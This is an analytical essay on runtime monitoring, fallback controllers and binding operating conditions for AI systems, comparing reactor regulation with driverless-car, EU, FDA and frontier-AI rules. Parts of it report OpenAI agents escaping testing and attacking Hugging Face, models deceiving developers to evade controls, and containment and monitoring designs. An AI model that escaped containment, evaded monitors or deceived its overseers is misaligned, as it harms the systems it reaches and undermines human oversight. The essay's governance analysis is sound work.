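A second kind of monitor compares the physical system's response with the model's prediction. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) uses the example of a bouncing ball. The model assumes that the ball leaves the floor as fast as it arrived, and a correct proof shows that it never rises above its starting height. A real ball might land at 5 metres per second and leave at 4, which violates the monitor's condition. The false assumption is harmless here because the real ball bounces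 lower than the model predicts. A violation therefore means that the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. The same is true of a reactor whose water tank is slightly lower than its safety analysis assumes.

A monitor also inherits any unrealistic physics in the model. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), named after the proof software that Platzer's group develops, includes a simple textbook car whose controller sets the speed directly. If the car is at position *p* and must stay above zero, its next velocity *v*⁺ has to satisfy

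*p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0,

where *T* is the time until the next decision. With the car 10 metres from the boundary and *T* at 0.5 seconds, the monitor permits an approach at 19 metres per second. In the model this is safe, since the controller can choose a much lower speed half a second later. A real car braking at 6 m/s² would need about 30 metres to stop. The formula follows correctly from a model that leaves out braking distance.

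Monitoring is also harder with real sensors, because their readings can differ from the true values. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose state is only partly visible.

### Handing control to a fallback

When a monitor finds a violation, something else has to take control. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to test new controllers safely on critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an untrusted high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a simple trusted controller that stands by, and a monitor that switches between them. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

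Apply this to the car, 50 metres from the obstacle on a dry road, and suppose that a neural network chooses its acceleration *a* every half second. Before accepting the choice, the monitor adds the distance the car would cover in that half second to the stopping distance from its new speed:

*vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*.

Accelerating at 2 m/s² gives a total of 47.0 metres, so the monitor allows it. Accelerating at 4 m/s² gives 50.8 metres, so the monitor rejects it and the trusted controller brakes.

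The great advantage of Simplex is that engineers only have to verify the monitor and the fallback, which can be far simpler than the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback doesn't have to offer the same functions as the advanced controller. It only has to bring the system to safety, but that can still be demanding, since you can't simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

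But the fallback relies on the same tyres and road as the network. If the monitor assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² on a road that allows only 4, it will hand over too late for any controller to stop the car. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee a safe fallback only if the real system deviates from the model by no more than a known bound. Engineers could assume 4 m/s² in all weather, but at 20 metres per second the car would then need a 60-metre gap even on a dry road. A more cautious assumption reduces the need for measurement but also reduces performance.

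Two papers from 2026 extend monitoring beyond control decisions. *Synergistic Simplex* applies it to perception, where a backup that uses a different algorithm or sensor is less likely to repeat a trained network's mistake than a second copy of that network. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* addresses commands that cause no collision but make the rest of a trip impossible, for instance by using too much of the remaining budget.

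Proofs also need maintenance when the software that checks them changes. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies both techniques to Autoware, an open-source system for automated driving. Although the earlier theorems still held, the researchers had to redo their proofs from scratch because the current version of the theorem prover KeYmaera X lacked several automated proof steps that the originals used. The researchers also proved that the vehicle can reach its target, which rules out a controller that stays safe by never moving.

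### Sorting the assumptions

The assumptions behind a guarantee differ greatly in how well anyone can check them. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Assumption | Example for the car | Check during use | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantities | Speed, gap, braking power | Sensors, with an allowance for error | Weakness that appears only under load |
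| Integrity of code and hardware | The car runs the verified program | Digital signatures, tamper detection | Attacks on the physics of the chips |
| Limits on disturbances | Slope and wind stay within a range | Comparison of actual and predicted motion | A larger disturbance still to come |
| Error rates of perception | The camera rarely misses an obstacle | Comparison of sensors, counts of errors | Mistakes that the sensors share |
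| Human behaviour | Pedestrians don't step out at the last moment | Comparison with the behaviour that the model allows | A surprise that leaves no time to react |
| The specification itself | Avoiding collisions is what matters | No instrument, only human judgement | Harms that nobody wrote down |

A computer can confirm before each start that its program is bit-for-bit identical to the one engineers verified. Most reactor equipment can't be checked this well. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Their proposed remedy includes formally verified chips and a protocol that reliably reveals tampering.

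A record with no disturbances above the assumed limit can be mistaken for proof that none will occur. A 5 percent downhill slope takes about 0.5 m/s² off the car's braking, and a map or sensor can reveal it in advance. But a monitor can detect a gust of wind that exceeds the assumed limit only once it has arrived, so the guarantee needs enough margin for the fallback to cope with it.

### Counting perception errors

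Some assumptions are about probabilities, such as a camera system missing no more than 1 obstacle in 10,000. No single reading can confirm a rate, so engineers have to count errors over many trials. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, which says that if a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, its failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one failure occurs.

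Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. The test supports that conclusion, but only weakly, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of completing it. For 95 percent confidence, the car would have to drive 3 million miles without needing the driver.

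The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 30,000 in 50 minutes, but they all show the same stretch of road in the same light, so they count as far fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

Changing conditions do more damage. Suppose a camera passes all 30,000 trials in dry weather and then goes into service somewhere with rain on a tenth of its trips. If it misses 1 obstacle in 100 in the rain, its overall failure rate is at least

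0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,

ten times the supposed limit. The trials were sound, but they said nothing about rain. Engineers can partly guard against this by restricting the car to the conditions of the test, its operational design domain, and monitoring whether it stays inside. But that works only for differences they thought to look for. Other drivers may also become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them, so the system's own deployment can change the conditions. And a new version of the perception software may fail on different images, in which case the count has to start again.

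Counting failures is least informative when someone is trying to cause one. The rule of three treats trials as random draws from the conditions of use, but an attacker searches for the one image or prompt in a billion that works and then uses it repeatedly.

Comparing different sensors during operation gives some warning of errors. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But heavy snow may affect both, and then they can agree that the road is clear when it isn't. A defect shared by two reactor safety trains defeats redundancy in the same way.

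### People and purposes

Nobody can write equations that predict what a particular pedestrian will do. A world model can instead allow for a range of behaviour, and the verifier can require the system to be safe across all of it. This makes the assumption easier to defend but restricts the system. If anyone might step out 10 metres ahead, the car in the example can go no faster than about 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h. Narrowing the range permits higher speeds, but the guarantee then depends on pedestrians staying within the narrower range.

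For a chatbot, the equivalent assumptions are about what users want and what they will do with an answer. A monitor can record the conversation, but the same question about a drug dose might come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning. The consequences may also occur weeks later, where the monitor can't detect them. An error in these assumptions may therefore never produce a reading to compare with a limit.

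The specification is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of requiring a chatbot never to give "harmful" advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding advice that the system believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

Engineers could use a measurable substitute for harm, as reactor designers do when they limit cladding temperature to protect the public from radiation. This works for a reactor because physics connects cladding temperature to the release of radiation, and setting a limit doesn't change that connection. An AI system that optimises for a measurable substitute may produce outputs that score well and still do harm, even if the substitute tracked harm reliably beforehand.

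### Is the world too complex to model?

A common objection to provable safety is that no world model could be accurate enough for a general-purpose system. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in part, that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. That is the right way to report a result, but someone has to specify how large the uncertainty is. In the formula (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, *ε* is an assumption, and for events as rare and varied as the misuse of a general model, there may be no set of independent trials from which to estimate it.

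They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a system could cause damage by predicting the results of one successful plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. People might also be unable to inspect the system's knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, which is one reason they suggest allowing for ranges of behaviour.

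Their strongest reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A developer who relies on testing assumes that the tests resemble real use, often without writing this down. Regulators and outsiders can challenge a written assumption, much as engineers can challenge a limit once they have its Bases. But an explicit assumption may still be impossible to measure. For example, the assumption that users will not combine an AI's answers to build a weapon is clear, but no instrument can confirm it.

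The prospects are better for narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted location or for a limited time. ARIA's cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents. A proof that an agent cannot open files outside its own folder rests mainly on assumptions about code, hardware and the attacker's abilities. The operator can check many of these assumptions by machine. The proof holds however capable the agent is, provided those assumptions remain true. It does not limit what the agent writes to people who are allowed to read its answers.

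## Which existing rules hold AI systems to stated operating conditions?

An operating condition, even one as easy to measure as a car's speed, protects people only if someone has a duty to keep to it. US law specifies who sets each limit for a reactor, who tests it, who acts on a breach and who permits a restart. Several existing rules for AI assign some of these responsibilities, but none assigns all of them.

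### Driverless cars in California

California's permits for driverless cars come closest to holding AI systems to stated operating conditions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026 that also allow driverless trucks on the road, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer may not sell self-driving cars or offer rides in them until the DMV approves its permit application.

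In the application, the manufacturer declares an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it designed the car to drive itself. It must also list conditions the car cannot handle reliably (the regulation's examples include fog, black ice and construction zones) and describe what the car does when it encounters one. The car typically enters a "minimal risk condition", for instance by stopping clear of traffic.

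The manufacturer must certify that its cars are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside the declared domain. Software can enforce a map boundary quite well because it tracks the car's position. To enforce a limit on fog or construction zones, it must first detect that the car has entered one, so the same certificate covers limits that differ greatly in reliability.

Before applying for approval, the maker of an ordinary car must test it for at least 50,000 miles across the intended domain. By the rule of three, driving that far without a crash would show with 95 percent confidence only that the car crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles, and human drivers crash far less often than that. Approval must therefore rest mainly on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

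A manufacturer needs prior approval to add a type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, to change the operating hours, or to remove a listed restriction. New driving software is not on this list, so a manufacturer can replace the program that makes every driving decision without an amendment, as long as the declared conditions stay the same. Section 50.59, the equivalent rule for reactors, would require the operator to assess whether such a change made an accident more likely.

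The rules contain one deadline that resembles a completion time. Since July 2026, makers of driverless cars have had to certify that they will direct their fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from emergency services. The rules set manufacturers no deadline for withdrawing or repairing cars that keep leaving their domain for other reasons.

Manufacturers must report collisions, and each quarter they must report the miles driven and the cars that became stuck. They have no standing duty to report that a car drove outside its domain. The DMV can demand information about such a departure, but only after learning of it some other way, perhaps from a police officer's notice of a traffic violation or a video online. By contrast, a reactor operator must report operation prohibited by its specifications, even if nobody else would have found out.

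The DMV's powers are stronger once it does know. It can reduce the fleet size, operating hours or operating domain, or require a human test driver in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately, and a request for a hearing doesn't delay the order.

### The freeway bar on Waymo

The DMV used these powers in November 2026 against Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) dates the DMV's most recent approval of that domain to 21 November 2025. By the following spring, Waymo cars had driven into freeway sections closed for construction at least 13 times, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The federal road safety agency said that the driving system either failed to detect the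 closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. SelfDrivingCars360 reports that in one incident, seven cars entered by driving between the cones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Six cars enter closed freeway sections in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter a freeway construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May | Waymo halts freeway rides nationwide |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
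| Late July | Waymo resumes freeway rides after software updates |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | In San Francisco, a car tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's spokesperson blaming "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. That is a fair point about the outcome, but operating limits are supposed to work before anyone gets hurt, which is why a reactor operator can't excuse a broken diesel generator by pointing out that no pipe has burst.

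The restriction was also narrow, since Waymo's cars could stay on surface streets, where the company says it provides over half a million trips a week. Waymo went further than the order and stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Before freeway rides resume, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles "within their operational design domain", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV apparently expects the cars to cope with construction zones, rather than treating the zones as outside their permit. Excluding the zones from the permit would have done little, since a car that does not recognise a closure cannot stay out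 of it. A ban on all freeways is a much cruder limit, but the car can follow it because its map shows where the freeways are.

In July, Waymo announced that it had fixed the problem and resumed service. About 14 weeks later, its cars entered a construction closure again. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV's spokesperson said the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". This time the DMV decides when freeway service resumes. The failed fix is a good reason for somebody other than the company to look at the evidence, though one case does not prove that a regulator would have caught the failure.

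The regulation requires data on how the manufacturer has dealt with the deficiencies but sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. Suppose that cars had wrongly entered one closure for every 1,000 they approached. Waymo would then need about 3,000 approaches without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that the new rate was lower. It can't make these approaches on driverless rides on California freeways while the ban lasts. Simulation and test tracks can supply some of the evidence, and the order apparently allows freeway tests with a human at the wheel, since it covers only Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits. The ban has no end date and apparently still applied in early December 2026.

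### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more kinds of AI. Its main operating duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls safety equipment in a water supply. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider must write instructions for use that give the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the human oversight it needs. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow these instructions, monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data suit the system's purpose. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever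 is higher.

Suppose a provider tested its hiring tool only on applications in English. If an employer starts receiving many applications in Spanish, the tested accuracy no longer applies. The employer has to notice this, but the EU AI Act doesn't set how often to check or what share of Spanish applications would require the employer to stop using the tool. If the provider put both in the instructions, they would bind the employer much as a surveillance requirement binds a reactor operator. But providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so usually no outside body reviews the instructions first. A provider has some reason to write them narrowly and leave its customers responsible for everything else.

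A deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and, without undue delay, inform the provider and the authorities. The Act does not say who may end the suspension. The provider must monitor how its systems perform throughout their lifetime. It must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, but within 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

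These reports depend on harm. If the hiring tool is used for a year to rank kinds of applications it was never tested on, the provider may not have to report anything unless someone can link the tool to a serious breach of applicants' rights. A reactor operator would have to report a comparable departure from its operating limits even if it caused no harm.

These rules have little practical force yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. The provisions on monitoring and incident reports cover the same high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before those dates.

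### Medical AI that changes under a plan

Providers often want to retrain an AI system after its release, and a rule against all changes would stop them from correcting its mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it still has to apply for any other significant change.

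Reactor operators have a similar freedom under section 50.59, which applies eight general questions to whatever change they think of. An FDA plan names the changes beforehand and gives each one a test, so it leaves less to the manufacturer's judgement. The quality of the test then matters a great deal. Suppose a plan lets the maker of a cancer-detection program install a retrained version if it finds at least 90 percent of the cancers in a sample of 500. A version that really finds only 89 percent has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and tests each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is

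1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94 percent.

A sound plan must therefore limit the number of attempts or set the pass mark above the required accuracy, just as nuclear engineers build a margin into a trip setpoint.

A change control plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes, but it may not cover a hospital buying a different scanner, which also changes the conditions in which the program works. The device's labelling states its approved use, but doctors may legally use it in other ways because the FDA does not regulate how they practise medicine. The conditions therefore bind the company that makes the program much more firmly than the people who run it, whereas a nuclear plant's licence binds the organisation that runs the reactor.

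Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. If a manufacturer withdraws a faulty update on its own initiative, it can usually decide when to return the device to use, although the FDA can order a recall in serious cases.

### Frontier models

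The most capable general-purpose models have much looser rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

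SB 53 turns some of a company's promises into legal duties. But the company writes the promises, no regulator approves them, and the company can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that commits to a precise limit takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Reactor operators can't reduce their legal risk by setting vaguer limits, because the NRC has to approve the limits.

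The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not fit either category.

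New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have set a real condition on deployment by prohibiting the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that prohibition with duties close to California's, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the more direct power to demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine providers that refuse.

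### What OpenAI has promised

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI distinguished it from the company's older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The new framework covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally, where the danger is that they circumvent oversight. It is less clear how far the framework applies to the training and testing of unreleased models.

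According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on unreleased, experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

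OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the measures now in place. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment, which is a kind of surveillance requirement. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

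The most precise figure is for how quickly a model can be halted. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, connected to every research job that runs a model, that stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. Reactor control rods use the same principle, falling into the core if their magnets lose power.

But the 35 seconds start with the decision to halt. The Hugging Face attack lasted about 6,000 times as long, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, so a faster halt would have made almost no difference. Reactor completion times have the same weakness, because they also exclude the time before anyone notices the problem. OpenAI's continual containment tests and monitoring of its agents probably matter more than the speed of the switch.

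In September OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. This means that nobody can yet hold OpenAI to a full safety case.

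OpenAI decided when to pause in September and when to resume, and no law required it to ask anyone. SB 53 can make such measures enforceable only as far as the company includes them in its published framework. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a lawsuit on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and one of its central claims is that OpenAI misled the public because it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state wins, promises made outside any framework could have legal consequences too. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the state says it is still struggling to get a full list of the incidents, whereas the NRC's inspectors can read a plant's records on site.

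### The bill that Anthropic circulated

A federal law could replace some of these state rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Firms that evaluate models would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

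Who has the burden of proof matters more here than the size of any penalty. A reactor operator has to show that its plant is safe, and a car manufacturer whose permit the DMV suspends must show why the suspension should end. The draft would put the burden on the government, which usually knows less about the model than its developer does. A court test protects companies from arbitrary bans, which are a reasonable concern while regulators lack settled standards for judging a model. But an imminent catastrophe is very hard to prove in advance. The government could much more easily prove that a developer had broken a stated condition, such as keeping a model off the internet, and a law could let it act on that alone.

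| Regime | Who writes the conditions? | Are they binding? | Tests during use | Deadline for action | What must be reported? | Who permits a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Operator proposes, NRC approves | Yes, as part of the licence | At set intervals | Minutes to weeks, depending on the fault | Certain departures and events, within 1 hour to 60 days | Operator after a repair; the Commission after a breach of a safety limit |
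| California driverless cars | Manufacturer declares, DMV approves | Yes, through the permit | No set intervals | Two minutes to direct cars away from an emergency; otherwise none | Collisions, stuck cars and mileage; departures from the domain on request | DMV, if it imposed the restriction |
| EU high-risk AI | Provider | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Monitoring, with no set intervals | Suspension if the system presents a risk, with no fixed time | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Not specified for a deployer's own suspension |
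| FDA change control plans | Manufacturer proposes, FDA authorises | Yes, for the manufacturer | Before each planned update | Set by the plan, if at all | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Usually the manufacturer |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Developer | Yes, but the developer can change them | Whatever the developer's framework contains | None fixed by law | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Developer |
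| OpenAI's own measures | OpenAI | Only as far as another law makes them so | Continual containment tests | 35 seconds from a decision to halt | Whatever OpenAI chooses, beyond its legal duties | OpenAI |

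## What would binding operating conditions for an AI system look like, and where would they fail?

A reactor's limiting condition for operation (LCO) includes a limit, the circumstances in which it applies, a test, a written reason, and an action with a deadline. An LCO would be easiest to write for an AI system that already has a proof based on physical assumptions, such as the controller that brakes for a stationary obstacle.

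### A driverless truck in a freight yard

One hypothetical example is a driverless truck that moves containers around a fenced port. A neural network drives it, and a verified monitor applies the brakes whenever waiting any longer would leave too little room to stop. The truck travels at up to 20 metres per second, which is fast for a yard but matches the earlier example. With that example's reaction time of 0.5 seconds and gap of 50 metres, the brakes must slow the truck at a rate of at least 5 m/s². The required test result is at least 6 m/s², to allow for test error.

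The draft below is an illustration. No regulator has adopted it.

| Part | Illustrative specification for braking |
|---|---|
| Limit | Measured braking of at least 6 m/s² |
| Applicability | Whenever the truck drives itself |
| Condition A: measured braking of at least 5 but below 6 m/s² | Within 10 seconds, cap the speed at 18 m/s and set the monitor's braking value to 4 m/s² |
| Condition B: measured braking below 5 m/s², or action A late | Stop, and move only for repairs and tests until a test gives at least 5 m/s² |
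| Surveillance | A hard stop from 10 m/s on a test strip, with the heaviest permitted load, at the start of every shift. Repeat after rain, frost or a spill, before normal driving resumes |
| Report | Within 30 days, if the truck drove outside the limit and the action was late or missing, even if staff discover this afterwards |
| Basis | The proof needs 5 m/s² at 20 m/s with a 50-metre gap. The other 1 m/s² covers test error |

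The speed cap comes from the proof. A measured value of 5 may mean a true value of 4, and the truck can then stop within 50 metres if

*v*/2 + *v*²/8 ≤ 50.

Multiplying by 8 gives *v*² + 4*v* ≤ 400, and therefore

*v* ≤ √404 − 2 ≈ 18.1 m/s, or about 65 km/h.

The proof holds again up to that speed, even with the weaker braking. The draft rounds down to 18 because at exactly 18.1 the truck would need about a millimetre more stopping distance than it has.

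Condition A also changes the monitor's braking value, because the cap alone would not be enough. If the monitor kept its old value of 5 m/s², it would calculate that a truck doing 18 m/s can stop in 41.4 metres, and could let the truck get that close to an obstacle before braking. The truck would really need 49.5 metres, so it would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

The deadline is much shorter than a reactor's because emergencies are much more common. An accident that happens once in 10,000 years has less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening during the 72 hours allowed to repair a diesel generator. In a busy yard, something might force an emergency stop every ten hours of driving. A truck driven at the wrong speed for an hour would then have about a 10 percent chance of needing more braking than it has, compared with about 1 in 3,600 for ten seconds. A dispatcher can't reliably react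 that fast, so software has to impose the cap.

Even this specification has gaps. The test measures grip on one strip of tarmac, and a patch of oil elsewhere in the yard could be far more slippery. The reaction time and sensor range also need their own limits and tests. The proof covers only stationary obstacles. Two trucks that each need 50 metres to stop would need 100 metres if they met head-on, so the operator would have to make the lanes one-way. One-way lanes would be an operating restriction under the NRC's second criterion, which covers the starting conditions an analysis assumes.

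### A general-purpose software agent

Now take an AI agent that answers a shop's customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It runs on a general-purpose language model, and nobody has an equation for what it will do next. A regulator could still write conditions for it. This draft is also an illustration:

| Condition | Check | Action if the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the approved model version | Compare a digital fingerprint at every start | Start the last approved version instead |
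| It uses only the listed tools | A gateway outside the model inspects every call | Refuse the call, and suspend the session after three refusals |
| It reaches only the listed network addresses | The gateway blocks all others, and an hourly probe tries a forbidden one | Cut the agent's network access within one minute |
| Monitoring is operable | Staff plant a forbidden action in the logs every day and see whether the alarm reaches someone who can stop the agent | Make the agent read-only within five minutes, and switch it off after an hour |
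| Only trained staff can change its instructions | Individual login | End the session and undo the change |
| The model has no aims that conflict with the company's | No accepted measurement | None that depends on a measurement |

The requirement to be "operable" matters as much for monitoring software as it does for a pump. The software can record everything the agent does and still fail if its alarm goes to an employee who has left, so the daily test has to include the person who receives the alarm.

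Some of the checks are weaker than they look. A shop that rents its model over the internet can't inspect the model's files and has to rely on a signed statement from the developer. The hourly probe can find a hole only on the routes it tests, so it would have shortened the attack on Hugging Face only if it had happened to test the route that OpenAI's agents used.

People worried about advanced AI would most like to enforce the condition on aims. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, reported that there was no known way to guarantee that a powerful model reveals its beliefs accurately. They also found no case where research on the inner workings of models had produced results that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A regulator could fill the empty cell with a score on some honesty test, but that would bind the company to the score without measuring the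 system's aims.

### Conditions without a proof

An inspector can enforce the conditions on version, tools, network, monitoring and users without a formal guarantee. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways without relying on such a guarantee.

But without a proof, compliance doesn't guarantee safety. If the truck meets its specification and the other assumptions hold, it stops in time, but the shop's agent can meet every measurable condition and still use a permitted tool to cheat a customer. Nor can anyone derive the limits themselves, such as whether the agent should have ten tools or twelve. When a condition fails, nobody can calculate a compensating action like the truck's speed cap of 18 m/s, or work out how much relaxing a limit would reduce safety. The Bases (the written reasons for each limit) would therefore record somebody's judgement rather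 than a derivation.

For some kinds of damage, an analysis of the agent's permissions can replace an analysis of its mind. Suppose the gateway limits refunds to $200 each and 50 a day, and staff check the accounts every three days. The most the shop can lose before someone notices is

200 × 50 × 3 = $30,000.

That bound holds whatever the model's aims are, and even if someone has tricked it, as long as the gateway works and the check catches false refunds. It also provides a remedial action. If the accountant falls ill and six days pass between checks, limiting refunds to 25 a day keeps the loss within $30,000.

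The method fails where a single action can do unlimited harm. For example, one message can leak the whole customer database, and a daily cap on messages would not prevent that.

### Should developers have to prove safety first?

Many researchers want to go beyond limits on use and have advanced AI licensed roughly as the NRC licenses reactors. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties and international agencies, but a newer group deals with domestic safety regulation. Hatz found that group quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks.

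Wasil and colleagues propose that before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a developer should have to show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by the regulator. Their example thresholds are a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock. They cite the NRC's requirement that a reactor design keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

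The main objection to regulating AI this way is that no analysis yet exists from which to derive the limits. Engineers calculate the reactor figure, a rate per year, from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The illustrative AI thresholds don't specify a period, and nobody has decades of data on the parts of a model that might help build a weapon. Nobody can run trials of a catastrophe either, and by the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000.

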